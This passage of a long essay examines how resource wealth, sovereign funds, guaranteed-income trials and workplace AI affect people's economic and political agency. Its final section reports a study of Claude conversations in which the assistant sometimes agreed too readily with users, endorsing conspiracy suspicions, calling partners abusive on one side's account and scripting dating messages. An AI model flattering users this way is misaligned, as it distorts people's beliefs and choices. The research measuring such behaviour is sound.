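Andersen and Ross also think most of the two centuries of data are irrelevant. In 1918, Mexico became the first country to produce at least $100 worth of oil per person, adjusted for inflation, and as late as 1949 only four countries did. A few Western companies kept most of the profits. Then, mainly in the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

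If oil hinders democracy by giving governments revenue, the effect should have begun at about this time, and it apparently did. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted as oil producers only countries with at least 500 dollars of oil income per person. Keeping Haber and Menaldo's model, which compares each country with itself, they also allowed oil's effect to change around 1980 and found that oil reduced democracy after that point.

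The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on the year Andersen and Ross choose for the break. In a model they consider more plausible, an extra 2,618 dollars of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. They estimate that oil explains between 3 and 4.5 per cent of the variation in democracy within the countries it affects, so even if they are right, most of that variation depends on other things. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because the records of it are too unreliable.

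Oil money seems to do little harm to countries that are already democratic. Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the resource curse may exist only at certain times, such as after the price rises of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada industrialised partly on income from natural resources and remained democratic. Oil arguably paid for several decades of democracy in Venezuela.

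Profits from AI now go mainly to private companies, as most oil profits did before the 1970s, and governments still depend mainly on taxes that people pay. If oil is a good guide, the greatest danger to democracy would come later, when governments started to depend on AI income themselves. Having the state take a large share of the profits to protect the public could therefore increase that danger. But oil may be a poor guide, because the oil companies were mostly foreign, while the largest AI companies can lobby and support candidates in their own countries.

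### When the oil runs down

If oil money lets rulers ignore people, rulers should have to pay more attention when that money declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this on 36 countries where oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. The study followed each country's democracy score from ten years before the peak to twenty years after. It controlled for lasting differences between countries and for the general trend among the 36, so that a worldwide wave of democracy would not look like an effect of oil.

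Before the peak, the countries' scores followed the trend. Then they rose, and after 15 years they were about 9 percentage points above the trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, when governments were collecting most of the profits, and about 20 points in the six largest producers in that group. With so few countries, the difference between large and small producers could be due to chance.

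Ten years after their peaks, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic than before. This count has the same weakness that Andersen and Ross found in Haber and Menaldo's study. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in those decades, so the rise relative to the trend is better evidence.

The order of events also fits the theory. Government revenue started to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 per cent of GDP after ten years. Over the first six or seven years, pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not become more violent in response, perhaps because they could no longer afford to. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil, and in some of them the changes may have had another cause that arose around the time of the peak.

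This is more encouraging about oil states than about AI. People in these countries gained power because their governments ran short of money and probably needed them more. Drago and Laine point out that oil runs out, but AI income might never peak in the same way.

### Norway's fund

Norwegians governed themselves long before they had oil. All men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913. Drillers made the first big discovery in Norwegian waters in 1969. By then the country had strong unions, political parties used to handing over power, and a civil service that collected taxes from most of the population.

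Norway puts its oil and gas income into a fund that invests only abroad. At the end of September 2026 the fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or about 2.35 trillion dollars, according to Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar zarar etti* (2026). That is roughly 420,000 dollars per Norwegian. The government can use only a small part of the fund's income and saves the rest for future generations, according to Milliyet's *Norveç Varlık Fonu üçüncü çeyrekte zarar açıkladı* (2026).

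The rule is that withdrawals should average about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year, which is roughly what the government expects it to earn after inflation. At the September value, this would be 660 billion kroner, or about 12,600 dollars per person. The money goes into the ordinary state budget, where it pays for things like hospitals and pensions. The fund has done better than the rule assumes. Between 1998 and 2025 it earned 4.3 per cent a year after inflation and costs, according to NBIM's *Key figures*. (NBIM, Norges Bank Investment Management, is the part of the central bank that runs the fund.)

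The rule sets an average because the fund's value fluctuates. NBIM's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026) reported that the fund earned 1,753 billion kroner in the first half of 2026. Over the next three months the fund shrank by 670 billion kroner, about as much as the government would normally spend from it in a year. Most of the fall came from a stronger krone. If the fund paid people a share of each quarter's results, a household could receive a large payment in June and nothing in September.

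The 3 per cent rule is not legally binding. Parliament endorsed it as a guideline, and a majority could abandon it in the next budget. Norway therefore has much the same trouble binding itself to a promise as anyone else, except that voters can remove the people who make the decision. Norwegians also pay high taxes on their wages and spending, so the government has to consider their work as well as its investments.

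They have much less control over the companies that the fund invests in. It owns shares in about 7,100 companies, amounting to 1.5 per cent of all listed shares in the world, as Hindustan Times' *World's largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026) reports. Its holdings include a 65.4-billion-dollar stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. NBIM casts the shareholder votes, and the Ministry of Finance sets the fund's overall investment strategy.

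Suppose a Norwegian teacher wants Nvidia to stop selling chips to a particular army. She would have to persuade a political party, which would then have to win an election and change the oil fund's instructions. Even then, the fund would have only a small fraction of the votes at Nvidia's next annual meeting. Norwegians can decide through politics how much of the fund to spend, but their ownership of Nvidia is mostly a right to income.

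### Alaska's dividend

Alaska amended its constitution in 1976 to set up its own fund, which saves part of the state's oil money. Unlike Norway, it pays some of the returns directly to residents. Loria's *A Stimulus Checks Program That Paid $3,284 in Recent Years Is Coming* (2026) lists the amounts for 2022 to 2024, KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026) the amount for 2025, and Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) the amount for 2026.

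| Year | Payment per resident | Payment to a family of four |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 (including energy relief) | $13,136 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $5,248 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $6,808 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 (including $200 of energy relief) | $4,800 |

Alaska's 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history, adjusted for inflation. The 2026 dividend, excluding the energy payment, was the same dollar amount, so it was presumably worth even less.

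State law has a formula for the dividend, based on the fund's average returns over the previous five years, but the governor and the legislature settle the actual amount in each year's budget. The dividend competes with schools, roads and health care for money from the fund, and the state traditionally withdraws no more than 5 per cent of the fund's average value a year for all of these. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend.

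The argument over the 2026 payment was typical. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,600 per person. According to KTOO, this would have used more than $1.5 billion, about half of the state's savings, when oil prices were low. Some legislators thought the proposal was reckless, and others preferred to spend the money on public schools. The legislature settled on $1,000 plus $200 for energy.

Cutting the dividend works like a tax that takes the same amount from everybody. A family of four received 9,600 dollars less than it would have under the governor's proposal. That is 24 per cent of earnings for a family making 40,000 dollars a year, and 2.4 per cent for one making 400,000. Alaska has no state income tax, and richer families would usually lose more from a new one than from a dividend cut that raised the same amount. So a payment that everyone receives can still be easy to cut if the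 people with the most influence would rather lose it than pay a tax.

Alaska's politicians decide both the size of the payment and who gets it. Applicants must generally have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay (El Cronista, *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October*, 2026). People who spent part of that year in prison for a felony may get nothing. These conditions are mild compared with Kuwait's mass withdrawal of citizenship, and voters can press to change them.

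Alaska's dividend is too small to show much about how people would behave if they lived on one. A financial adviser in Anchorage recommends splitting the check equally between spending, saving and splurging, or $400 for each (White, 2026, *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*). The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced employment overall, although more people worked part-time. Most Alaskan adults still earn a wage, so they keep whatever leverage comes with a job.

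### What separates the three places

A Kuwaiti citizen almost certainly gets more from the state than an Alaskan gets in dividends, but can do less if the state cuts those benefits. An Alaskan who is angry about a dividend cut can vote against the politicians who made it. She may well lose, since other voters may prefer to spend the money on schools. But the winners also have to face the next election, so by Pettit's standard she is much less dominated than a Kuwaiti.

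| | Kuwait | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected legislature before large oil income | No | Yes | Yes |
| Income tax on residents | None | Yes | Federal, but not state |
| Who decides how to spend the oil money in 2026 | The emir and his ministers | An elected parliament | An elected legislature and governor |

Rentier theory puts a lot of weight on taxes, so it fits Alaska badly. The state has no income tax and pays its residents, yet it holds real elections. One possible reason is that Alaskans pay federal taxes and live under a national constitution that no governor can suspend. An explanation based on whether democracy or oil money came first fits all three places better. Norway and Alaska had elected legislatures before they had much oil money, while Kuwait's ruling family already had the money when it agreed to share power with an assembly. Caselli and Tesei's result also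 supports this explanation, as does the finding that Drago and Laine cite about states that were fairly democratic when they discovered oil.

Three cases cannot settle the question. When Norway found oil, it was already fairly rich, well educated and surrounded by friendly democracies. Kuwait is a small monarchy in a region with few democracies and some dangerous neighbours. Any of these differences might explain the outcomes, and nobody can observe how Norway would have developed if it had found oil before it had these advantages. The statistical studies address part of this objection by comparing each country with itself over time, but they leave most of the variation in democracy unexplained.

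We can't tell from Norway or Alaska how well good institutions alone would protect people from the owners of superintelligence. Norway has always had strong institutions, but its government has also always needed Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it would have had reasons to listen to them even if the institutions had been weaker. The same is true of Alaska. Kuwaitis have had an assembly but much less economic leverage, which is closer to what full automation would bring, and the emir was able to close the assembly by decree. But the assembly was much weaker than Norway's parliament to begin with, because the emir already chose the ministers and could dissolve it whenever he liked.

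## Guaranteed-income trials: what secure money does for personal and political agency

Kuwait, Norway and Alaska differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how the money itself affected the people who received it. Researchers can measure its effect by giving money to people chosen at random and comparing them with others in the same towns under the same laws. One large American trial grew partly out of Sam Altman's belief that people may need some form of basic income as AI replaces them in their jobs, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

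A regular payment might let someone quit a bad job, make longer-term plans such as moving to another city or opening a shop, or have the time and peace of mind to take part in politics. Researchers have measured each effect separately, with quite different results.

### A thousand dollars a month

In November 2020, two charities in Texas and Illinois began paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people got $50 a month. All 3,000 had signed up for a programme offering "$50 or more", and a lottery decided who got the $1,000. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they applied. Their average household income in 2019 was $29,900, so the larger payment equalled 40 per cent of that income. OpenResearch, a non-profit, led the study. Its last main survey had a 96 per cent response rate, which is very high for a trial of this length.

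Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues estimated how the money affected people's work and spending in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They revised their figures in January 2026. The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent margin of error, calculated from their standard errors.

| | People on $50 a month | Effect of $1,000 a month | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of paid work a week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
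| Share of people in work | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Weekly hours of participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| Spending a month | $4,169 | +$284 | +$188 to +$380 |

The size of the fall in employment is especially uncertain. It was 2.3 percentage points in surveys and 6.6 in employers' reports to the state, which miss some casual work. The 4.1 in the table combines the two. Partners seem to have cut their hours about as much as recipients did, but this result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes the researchers tested. Households earned about 28 cents less for every dollar they received.

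*Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024) reviewed several American trials and concluded that, on average, their results were consistent with no appreciable effect on work. Both findings could be right, because other programmes have generally paid less or for a shorter time. Baby's First Years, for example, gave new mothers $333 a month, and its evaluators found no effect on whether the mothers had jobs.

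### Leaving a job and finding another

A woman who can afford to leave a job she hates has gained some personal agency, although she appears in the statistics only as a fall in employment. Recipients spent much of their extra time on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues conclude that people place a high value on time away from work. The reduction in work came mainly from people leaving their main job rather than giving up a second one or cutting their hours, perhaps because low-paid workers often can't choose their hours. When the trial began, 44 per cent of employed participants wanted to work either more or less than they did.

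Recipients also took longer to find their next job, with the average spell out of work rising from 7.8 months to 8.6. They were more likely than the control group to have applied for work recently, but they applied for fewer jobs, about 4.7 in three months compared with 5.5. The difference in applications could be due to chance. Recipients may have been choosier or searched less hard.

Even if recipients were choosier about work, they didn't get better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues compared 35 features of the jobs people held, including pay, training and how fairly bosses treated them, and found no overall improvement. Recipients' average wage was 13 cents an hour lower, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents.

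One possible reason is that so few people in each area had the money. Suppose a warehouse near Dallas often cancels shifts at short notice. A recipient can quit, but the manager will replace her with someone who can't afford to quit, and so has no reason to change the schedule. If every worker in the area got $1,000 a month, the manager might have to offer regular shifts to keep workers. A trial that pays a few people in a big city can measure their freedom to leave, but not the bargaining power that all the workers would have together.

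People may also want to refuse demands from someone at home. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026) found limited changes in who had the power to make decisions in recipients' households. Some measures of violence between partners fell, particularly for women, but few people reported any violence and most of the estimates could be due to chance.

### Plans and promises

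The American recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived. They probably spent more than the extra $284 in the table, because people tend to under-report their spending in surveys. The payments also raised the share of people who moved to a different local labour market during the trial by about 1.8 percentage points, from about 12 per cent in the control group. Job prospects in the new places were not noticeably better on the whole, but people move for many reasons, and those who moved presumably preferred where they went.

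Recipients also became more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks. Few of them started one, and the businesses they described were small, such as a vending machine in an apartment block. The data are consistent with anything from no effect on starting businesses to an increase of 2.5 points. The estimate grew over the three years, so some people may have needed more time.

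*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes et al., 2024) found that recipients had much less stress and more secure access to food at first, but that these gains were short-lived. They used hospitals more, and their medical spending rose by about $20 a month. Their satisfaction with life also rose in the first year but returned to the control group's level by the second. This is discouraging for a welfarist, but the money was still useful in the third year, when recipients could afford things that the control group couldn't, even though they felt no better. Sen's warning that people adjust their desires to what they can get applies to people who become richer as well as to people who stay poor.

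Researchers in Kenya tested more directly whether people plan differently when they know that money will keep coming. In 2018 the charity GiveDirectly began paying people in about 200 villages in one of three ways. Some were promised $22.50 a month for 12 years, some got the same monthly amount for two years, and some got $500 all at once. After two years everyone had received roughly the same amount, either $500 or $540, but the people with the 12-year promise could expect another $2,700.

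*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) covers these first two years. In villages with a basic income, people set up more businesses and earned more from them. They did as much work as before in total, but less of it for employers and more for themselves. The lump sums did at least as much for the local economy as the long-term payments, while the two-year payments did noticeably less. Michigan Public (2023) reported that people given lump sums opened more businesses than people promised 12 years of payments, even though the promise was worth several times as much.

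Lump sums probably did well because a shop costs a lot to open and poor villagers find it hard to save or borrow. The gap between the two kinds of monthly payment is more relevant here, because they differed only in how long the payments were promised to last. A villager who expects ten more years of payments can put all her savings into a stall, since she can still buy food if it fails. Someone whose payments are about to stop has to keep some money in reserve.

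The promise could only have this effect if people believed it. If villagers had thought GiveDirectly might stop paying after two years, they would have had good reason to behave like the people whose payments really were about to stop. The household with the 180,000-dollar dividend has a similar problem every January. Even if the directors never cut the payment, knowing that they could might keep the household from using the money as freely as a guaranteed income. Welfarists, as well as Pettit, should count this as a harm of dependence.

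### Money and voting

Richer people vote more than poorer people, but *The Effect of Income on Turnout* notes that recent studies of windfalls did not find that receiving money makes someone more likely to vote. The paper describes this effect as widely assumed.

Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, tested whether a guaranteed income affects political attitudes and behavior among participants in the Texas and Illinois trial. They used repeated surveys, official registration and voting records, and five rounds of long interviews with some participants. The money had no detectable effect on political participation, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an increase as large as the turnout gap between richer and poorer people would suggest. Recipients' party loyalties, trust in government and support for democracy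 didn't change either.

A few attitudes did shift. Recipients liked their state's governor slightly better, although the governor had nothing to do with the payments. Their feelings towards their own and other racial groups also warmed by about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers think recipients were in a better mood and so judged others more generously. There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, whereas critics of basic income often fear the opposite.

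Interviews reported in OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggest why money made so little difference. Many people who avoided politics found it hostile or pointless, or felt they knew too little about it. One recipient started going to political events, but she credited a friend she had made while volunteering at a health clinic. Recipients also didn't become less active, which is some evidence against the fear that comfort will make people give up on politics, though three years on a modest extra income is a weak test.

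Finland's basic-income trial gave most recipients little or no extra money but removed conditions on what they received. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month, about the same as their unemployment benefit. They didn't have to look for work to get the money, and they kept it if they found a job. Job-centre officials didn't know who was in the trial and sanctioned 10 per cent of the recipients, but the sanctions didn't affect the basic income.

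Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, found that turnout in local elections four months into the trial was 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients than in the control group, where it was 36 per cent. The margin of error just includes zero, partly because electronic voting records covered only 655 of the 2,000 recipients. The researchers had expected the payments to matter most to people who vote occasionally. In the half of the sample with middling chances of voting, turnout was 6.5 points higher among recipients, and still 4.9 points higher at the 2019 national election, after the payments had stopped.

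More income doesn't seem to explain the increase. The recipients who gained financially were those who found jobs and kept the payment on top of their wages, and they didn't vote noticeably more. Turnout rose among those who stayed unemployed, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Among the minority who answered a survey, recipients also trusted parliament and politicians more. Hirvonen and colleagues think the payment's lack of conditions changed how people saw the state. This is consistent with Pettit's view, since a caseworker could no longer threaten to take away this part of a recipient's income.

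If so, the two trials' results are consistent. Voting didn't change when American charities gave people a lot of money without changing their dealings with government. It probably rose when the Finnish state stopped supervising people, even though most of them got no extra money. OpenResearch suggests that people respond politically when they can credit or blame the government for their income. That might also help explain the rise in turnout that *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?* (Loeffler, 2022) attributes to Alaska's dividend.

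The effects of money on voting may also take a generation to appear. In *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018) studied Cherokee families in North Carolina who began receiving a share of a casino's profits, which by Akee's account came to about $4,000 a year. The parents didn't vote any more than before. But children from the poorer families grew up to vote noticeably more often than the researchers would have expected without the payments, which narrowed the gap with children from richer families.

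The researchers compared how voting changed in families that did and didn't qualify for the money, but they didn't assign the payments at random. A casino can also bring jobs and better public services to the people who own it, and these could also have affected voting. The researchers counted votes in American elections, whereas the tribe's own elected government decides what to do with the casino profits. The figures would therefore miss any increase in parents' involvement in tribal politics, where it would have made most sense to defend their income.

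### If the payment were most of a person's income

Most people in these trials still depended mainly on work, and none of them was in the household's position, so their experience could overstate or understate how free life on a dividend would be.

The American payments lasted only three years, but recipients spent nearly all of the money straight away, so a permanent payment might not raise everyday spending much more. Economists usually assume that people spread a temporary windfall over their lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that recipients who did this would have saved about 90 per cent of the money and spent only about $95 more a month, in which case a permanent payment would have had a much larger effect. Permanence would probably matter more for decisions that are hard to reverse, because few people will abandon a career or begin a long training course on three years' money.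 Recipients also started looking harder for work in the last year. The trial therefore probably understates how far a permanent income would help people to refuse jobs and make plans, as the Kenyan results also suggest.

But the trial may overstate how secure people would be with a dividend that the directors could cut. The charities kept paying recipients whether or not they answered the researchers' questions, and interviews suggest that recipients believed the money would last the full three years.

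Recipients could also go back to work. Pay for low-wage jobs was rising fast at the time, and the extra $950 a month was only about a quarter of the income control households reported. A recipient who fell out with her boss could live on the payments until she found another job, and if the charity had stopped paying, she could have relied on her wages. The household has only the dividend, so it can't risk offending whoever pays it. The trials therefore probably make life on transfers look freer than it would be. The Kenyan business results probably overstate that freedom too, because the businesses might not survive competition from machines that did everything more cheaply. The results on moving home and studying for pleasure should carry over better, because neither would depend on the value of anyone's work.

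The charities' money also came from donors, many of them far away, so recipients didn't have to win an election or persuade taxpayers to keep it. The American trial therefore probably understates how much people would do to defend an income from the state, since pensioners, for example, can vote against a government that threatens their pensions. But the trial could also overstate how freely people would take part in politics, because the charities had no obvious reason to reward loyalty or punish criticism, and a government or company that supplied most of people's income might have one. If some Finns became more willing to vote once a caseworker could no longer threaten them, people could become less willing when a payer gains new ways to threaten them.

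## AI at work and in daily use: pay, discretion and judgement

People in the guaranteed-income trials got their money whether or not they produced anything, but most people who use AI still live on their wages. An office clerk who works faster with a chatbot's help gains only if her employer pays her more, asks less of her or lets her decide more about her work. People also ask AI assistants about their health, relationships and politics, and doing so could improve their judgement or replace it.

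### From saved hours to pay

Pass-through is the part of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. It is hard to measure because researchers rarely know both who uses AI and what those people earn. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked about 25,000 survey answers from late 2024 to Denmark's official monthly records of earnings and hours. The survey covered workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter early, including office clerks, teachers, journalists and software developers. The researchers compared chatbot users with similar people in the same occupations, before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

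Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9 per cent where employers encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent where they didn't, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Over the next two years, chatbots had no detectable effect on users' pay or hours, and the data rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3 per cent. They thought the result was partly explained by these small savings and by how little of the gain was passed on in pay.

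Suppose a clerk works 37 hours a week at 200 kroner an hour, earning 7,400 kroner. Saving 3 per cent of her time frees about 67 minutes. If she fills them with equally valuable work, her employer gains roughly 222 kroner a week. Her pay would rise by that amount if she received the whole gain, and by 22 kroner if she received 10 per cent of it. The study rules out average rises above 2 per cent, or 148 kroner in her case. So it can't show whether a worker with average time savings gets none of the gain or two thirds of it.

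A pay rise should be easier to detect among people who say they save more than an hour a day. Saving five hours a week would be worth 1,000 kroner to the clerk's employer, or 13.5 per cent of her pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found no rise for these people either, though some may overestimate how much time they save. When asked directly, 97.7 per cent of all users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

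About 85 per cent of chatbot users spent at least part of the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. AI also created some new tasks. A tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots, mostly from dealing with pupils who used them.

Workers may have accepted the same wage because their jobs became easier or more interesting, or because they had little to bargain with. A clerk can ask for a rise if she has a skill that job applicants lack, but they can use the same chatbot. Her employer's competitors can use it too, so customers may get much of the gain through lower prices, as they did with cotton cloth in industrial Britain.

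By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. Both studies could be right in principle, because comparing AI users with non-users would miss a rise that reached everyone in an occupation. But there is no sign of such a rise in Denmark, where the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 per cent of the country's total earnings and hours.

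Chatbot users in Denmark were, however, more likely to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support and office work, where people can often choose their own tools and don't need a particular qualification. The movers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish employees. This comparison overstates the effect of chatbots, since people often change occupation for better pay with or without AI. People who have just moved may also find chatbots more useful. But if chatbots help people qualify for other jobs, they make it easier to leave a bad boss, which gives even those who stay more personal agency.

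### More code and less review

The Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents wrote most of the code at some companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one such company, which has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally check before merging.

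| | Before the target | By the end of the study (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer a month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Typical size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share of activity outside working hours | 7% | 11% |

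Output per developer doubled in ten months, but AI may not explain all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two other methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

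Some of the gain went to the company that supplied the AI. Monthly spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The study measured output and review rather than pay, so the developers' share is unknown.

The developers could decide when to start using AI and how much to use it, and 113 of the 564 in the main sample never used it. But management chose the target and how to measure it. Some employers leave less choice. He and colleagues mention Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) describes an eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 workers, where AI led people to produce more rather than work less. The researchers warned that employers might come to expect the higher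 output all the time.

Other workers have gained some discretion. In Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 41 per cent of workers had tried them at work anyway. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported larger benefits, including greater job satisfaction. These workers have more choice about how to do a task, but that doesn't give them a say in how many tasks they get or what happens to the money they save their employer.

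Code review gives workers a different kind of say, because a reviewer can stop a change that she thinks is wrong. At the software company, the number of pull requests grew so fast that each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company handed much of the checking to AI, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The software did not obviously get worse, since developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, although this measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet. The lighter human review may have done the product little harm, but reviewers were objecting less often even though nobody had taken away their power to do so. The ministers that Kulveit and colleagues describe, who sign laws they can't understand, would lose power in much the same way.

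Writing more code does not necessarily produce anything that people want. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on more than 100,000 developers. AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. More new apps reached the app stores, with no matching increase in downloads. The researchers attribute this to the steps that still depend on people, such as testing a product and working out what users want.

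This may be one reason why pay has not risen much, since an app that nobody downloads brings in no revenue for an employer to share. It also suggests that the people who do the slow steps should have more bargaining power until someone automates those steps, because everyone else's output has to wait for them. In He and colleagues' company, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were within months of the announcement.

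### Jobs that young people don't get

People who already have jobs may see little change in their pay while others find it harder to get hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed group is therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

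Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to have AI do a task for them, and held steady or grew where people use it more as a helper. Base pay changed little, which fits the Danish results.

The switch to remote work could explain much of this. Many jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, and a firm may be less willing to hire beginners if it has to train them by video call. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the effects of remote work and AI together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared. Fortune (2026) reports that entry-level hiring in the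 four countries fell by 14 to 29 per cent, while senior hiring rose by 5 to 21 per cent. The timing also counts against AI as the original cause, since junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, and the gap remained. They add that it has kept widening into 2026, and that remote work would not obviously hurt young people more in jobs where AI replaces tasks than in jobs where it assists workers. But they do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they accept that it shrinks when they allow for differences in education and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

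Evidence from Denmark also casts some doubt on AI's role. Young people's employment fell in several occupations exposed to AI there too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that these workplaces could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of a 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment. This comparison would miss any firms that had not adopted chatbots but stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people. Remote work probably started the decline, and AI may well have prolonged it, but it is too early to say how much each contributed.

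If AI is contributing to a fall in graduate hiring, workers could lose bargaining power with little resistance. The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 knew that threshing machines had taken their winter work, and they lived near others in the same position. But a graduate who gets no replies to her applications can't tell whether AI, remote work or her CV is to blame. She can't strike because she has no job, and the people who might have been her colleagues are still employed.

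AI helps many beginners who get to use it. When three technology companies introduced an AI coding assistant, less experienced developers were more likely to use it and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. Another study found roughly equal gains for junior and senior engineers. Managers gained the most, with output rising by about 86 per cent, perhaps because many had written little code before. Sen would count it as a gain in capability when someone can do work she couldn't do before. But the same tool can weaken her position if it lets a firm manage with one beginner instead of two.

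### Whether users keep their own judgement

People can rely on AI for a skill without losing their independence. A sailor who uses satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars but can still choose where to go. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure when reliance on AI does reduce independence. They looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, moral judgements that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values. Two of them also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and others work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant they studied.

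The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest for each kind of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test on conversations that people had also rated, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

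Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

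In the most worrying conversations, Claude usually agreed too readily with what people believed, and rarely made things up. It told some users that their suspicions of a conspiracy were correct, and told others that a partner was abusive or a narcissist after hearing only one side of the story. Some people had it write every message to someone they were dating and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

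These ratings measure potential harm. Clear signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Some people who had sent messages Claude had written later told it that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

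Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of favourable ratings than average. The share was below average when people had acted against their values, but above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Zuckerberg expects people to reject agents they can't trust, but people may trust an agent because it agrees with them.

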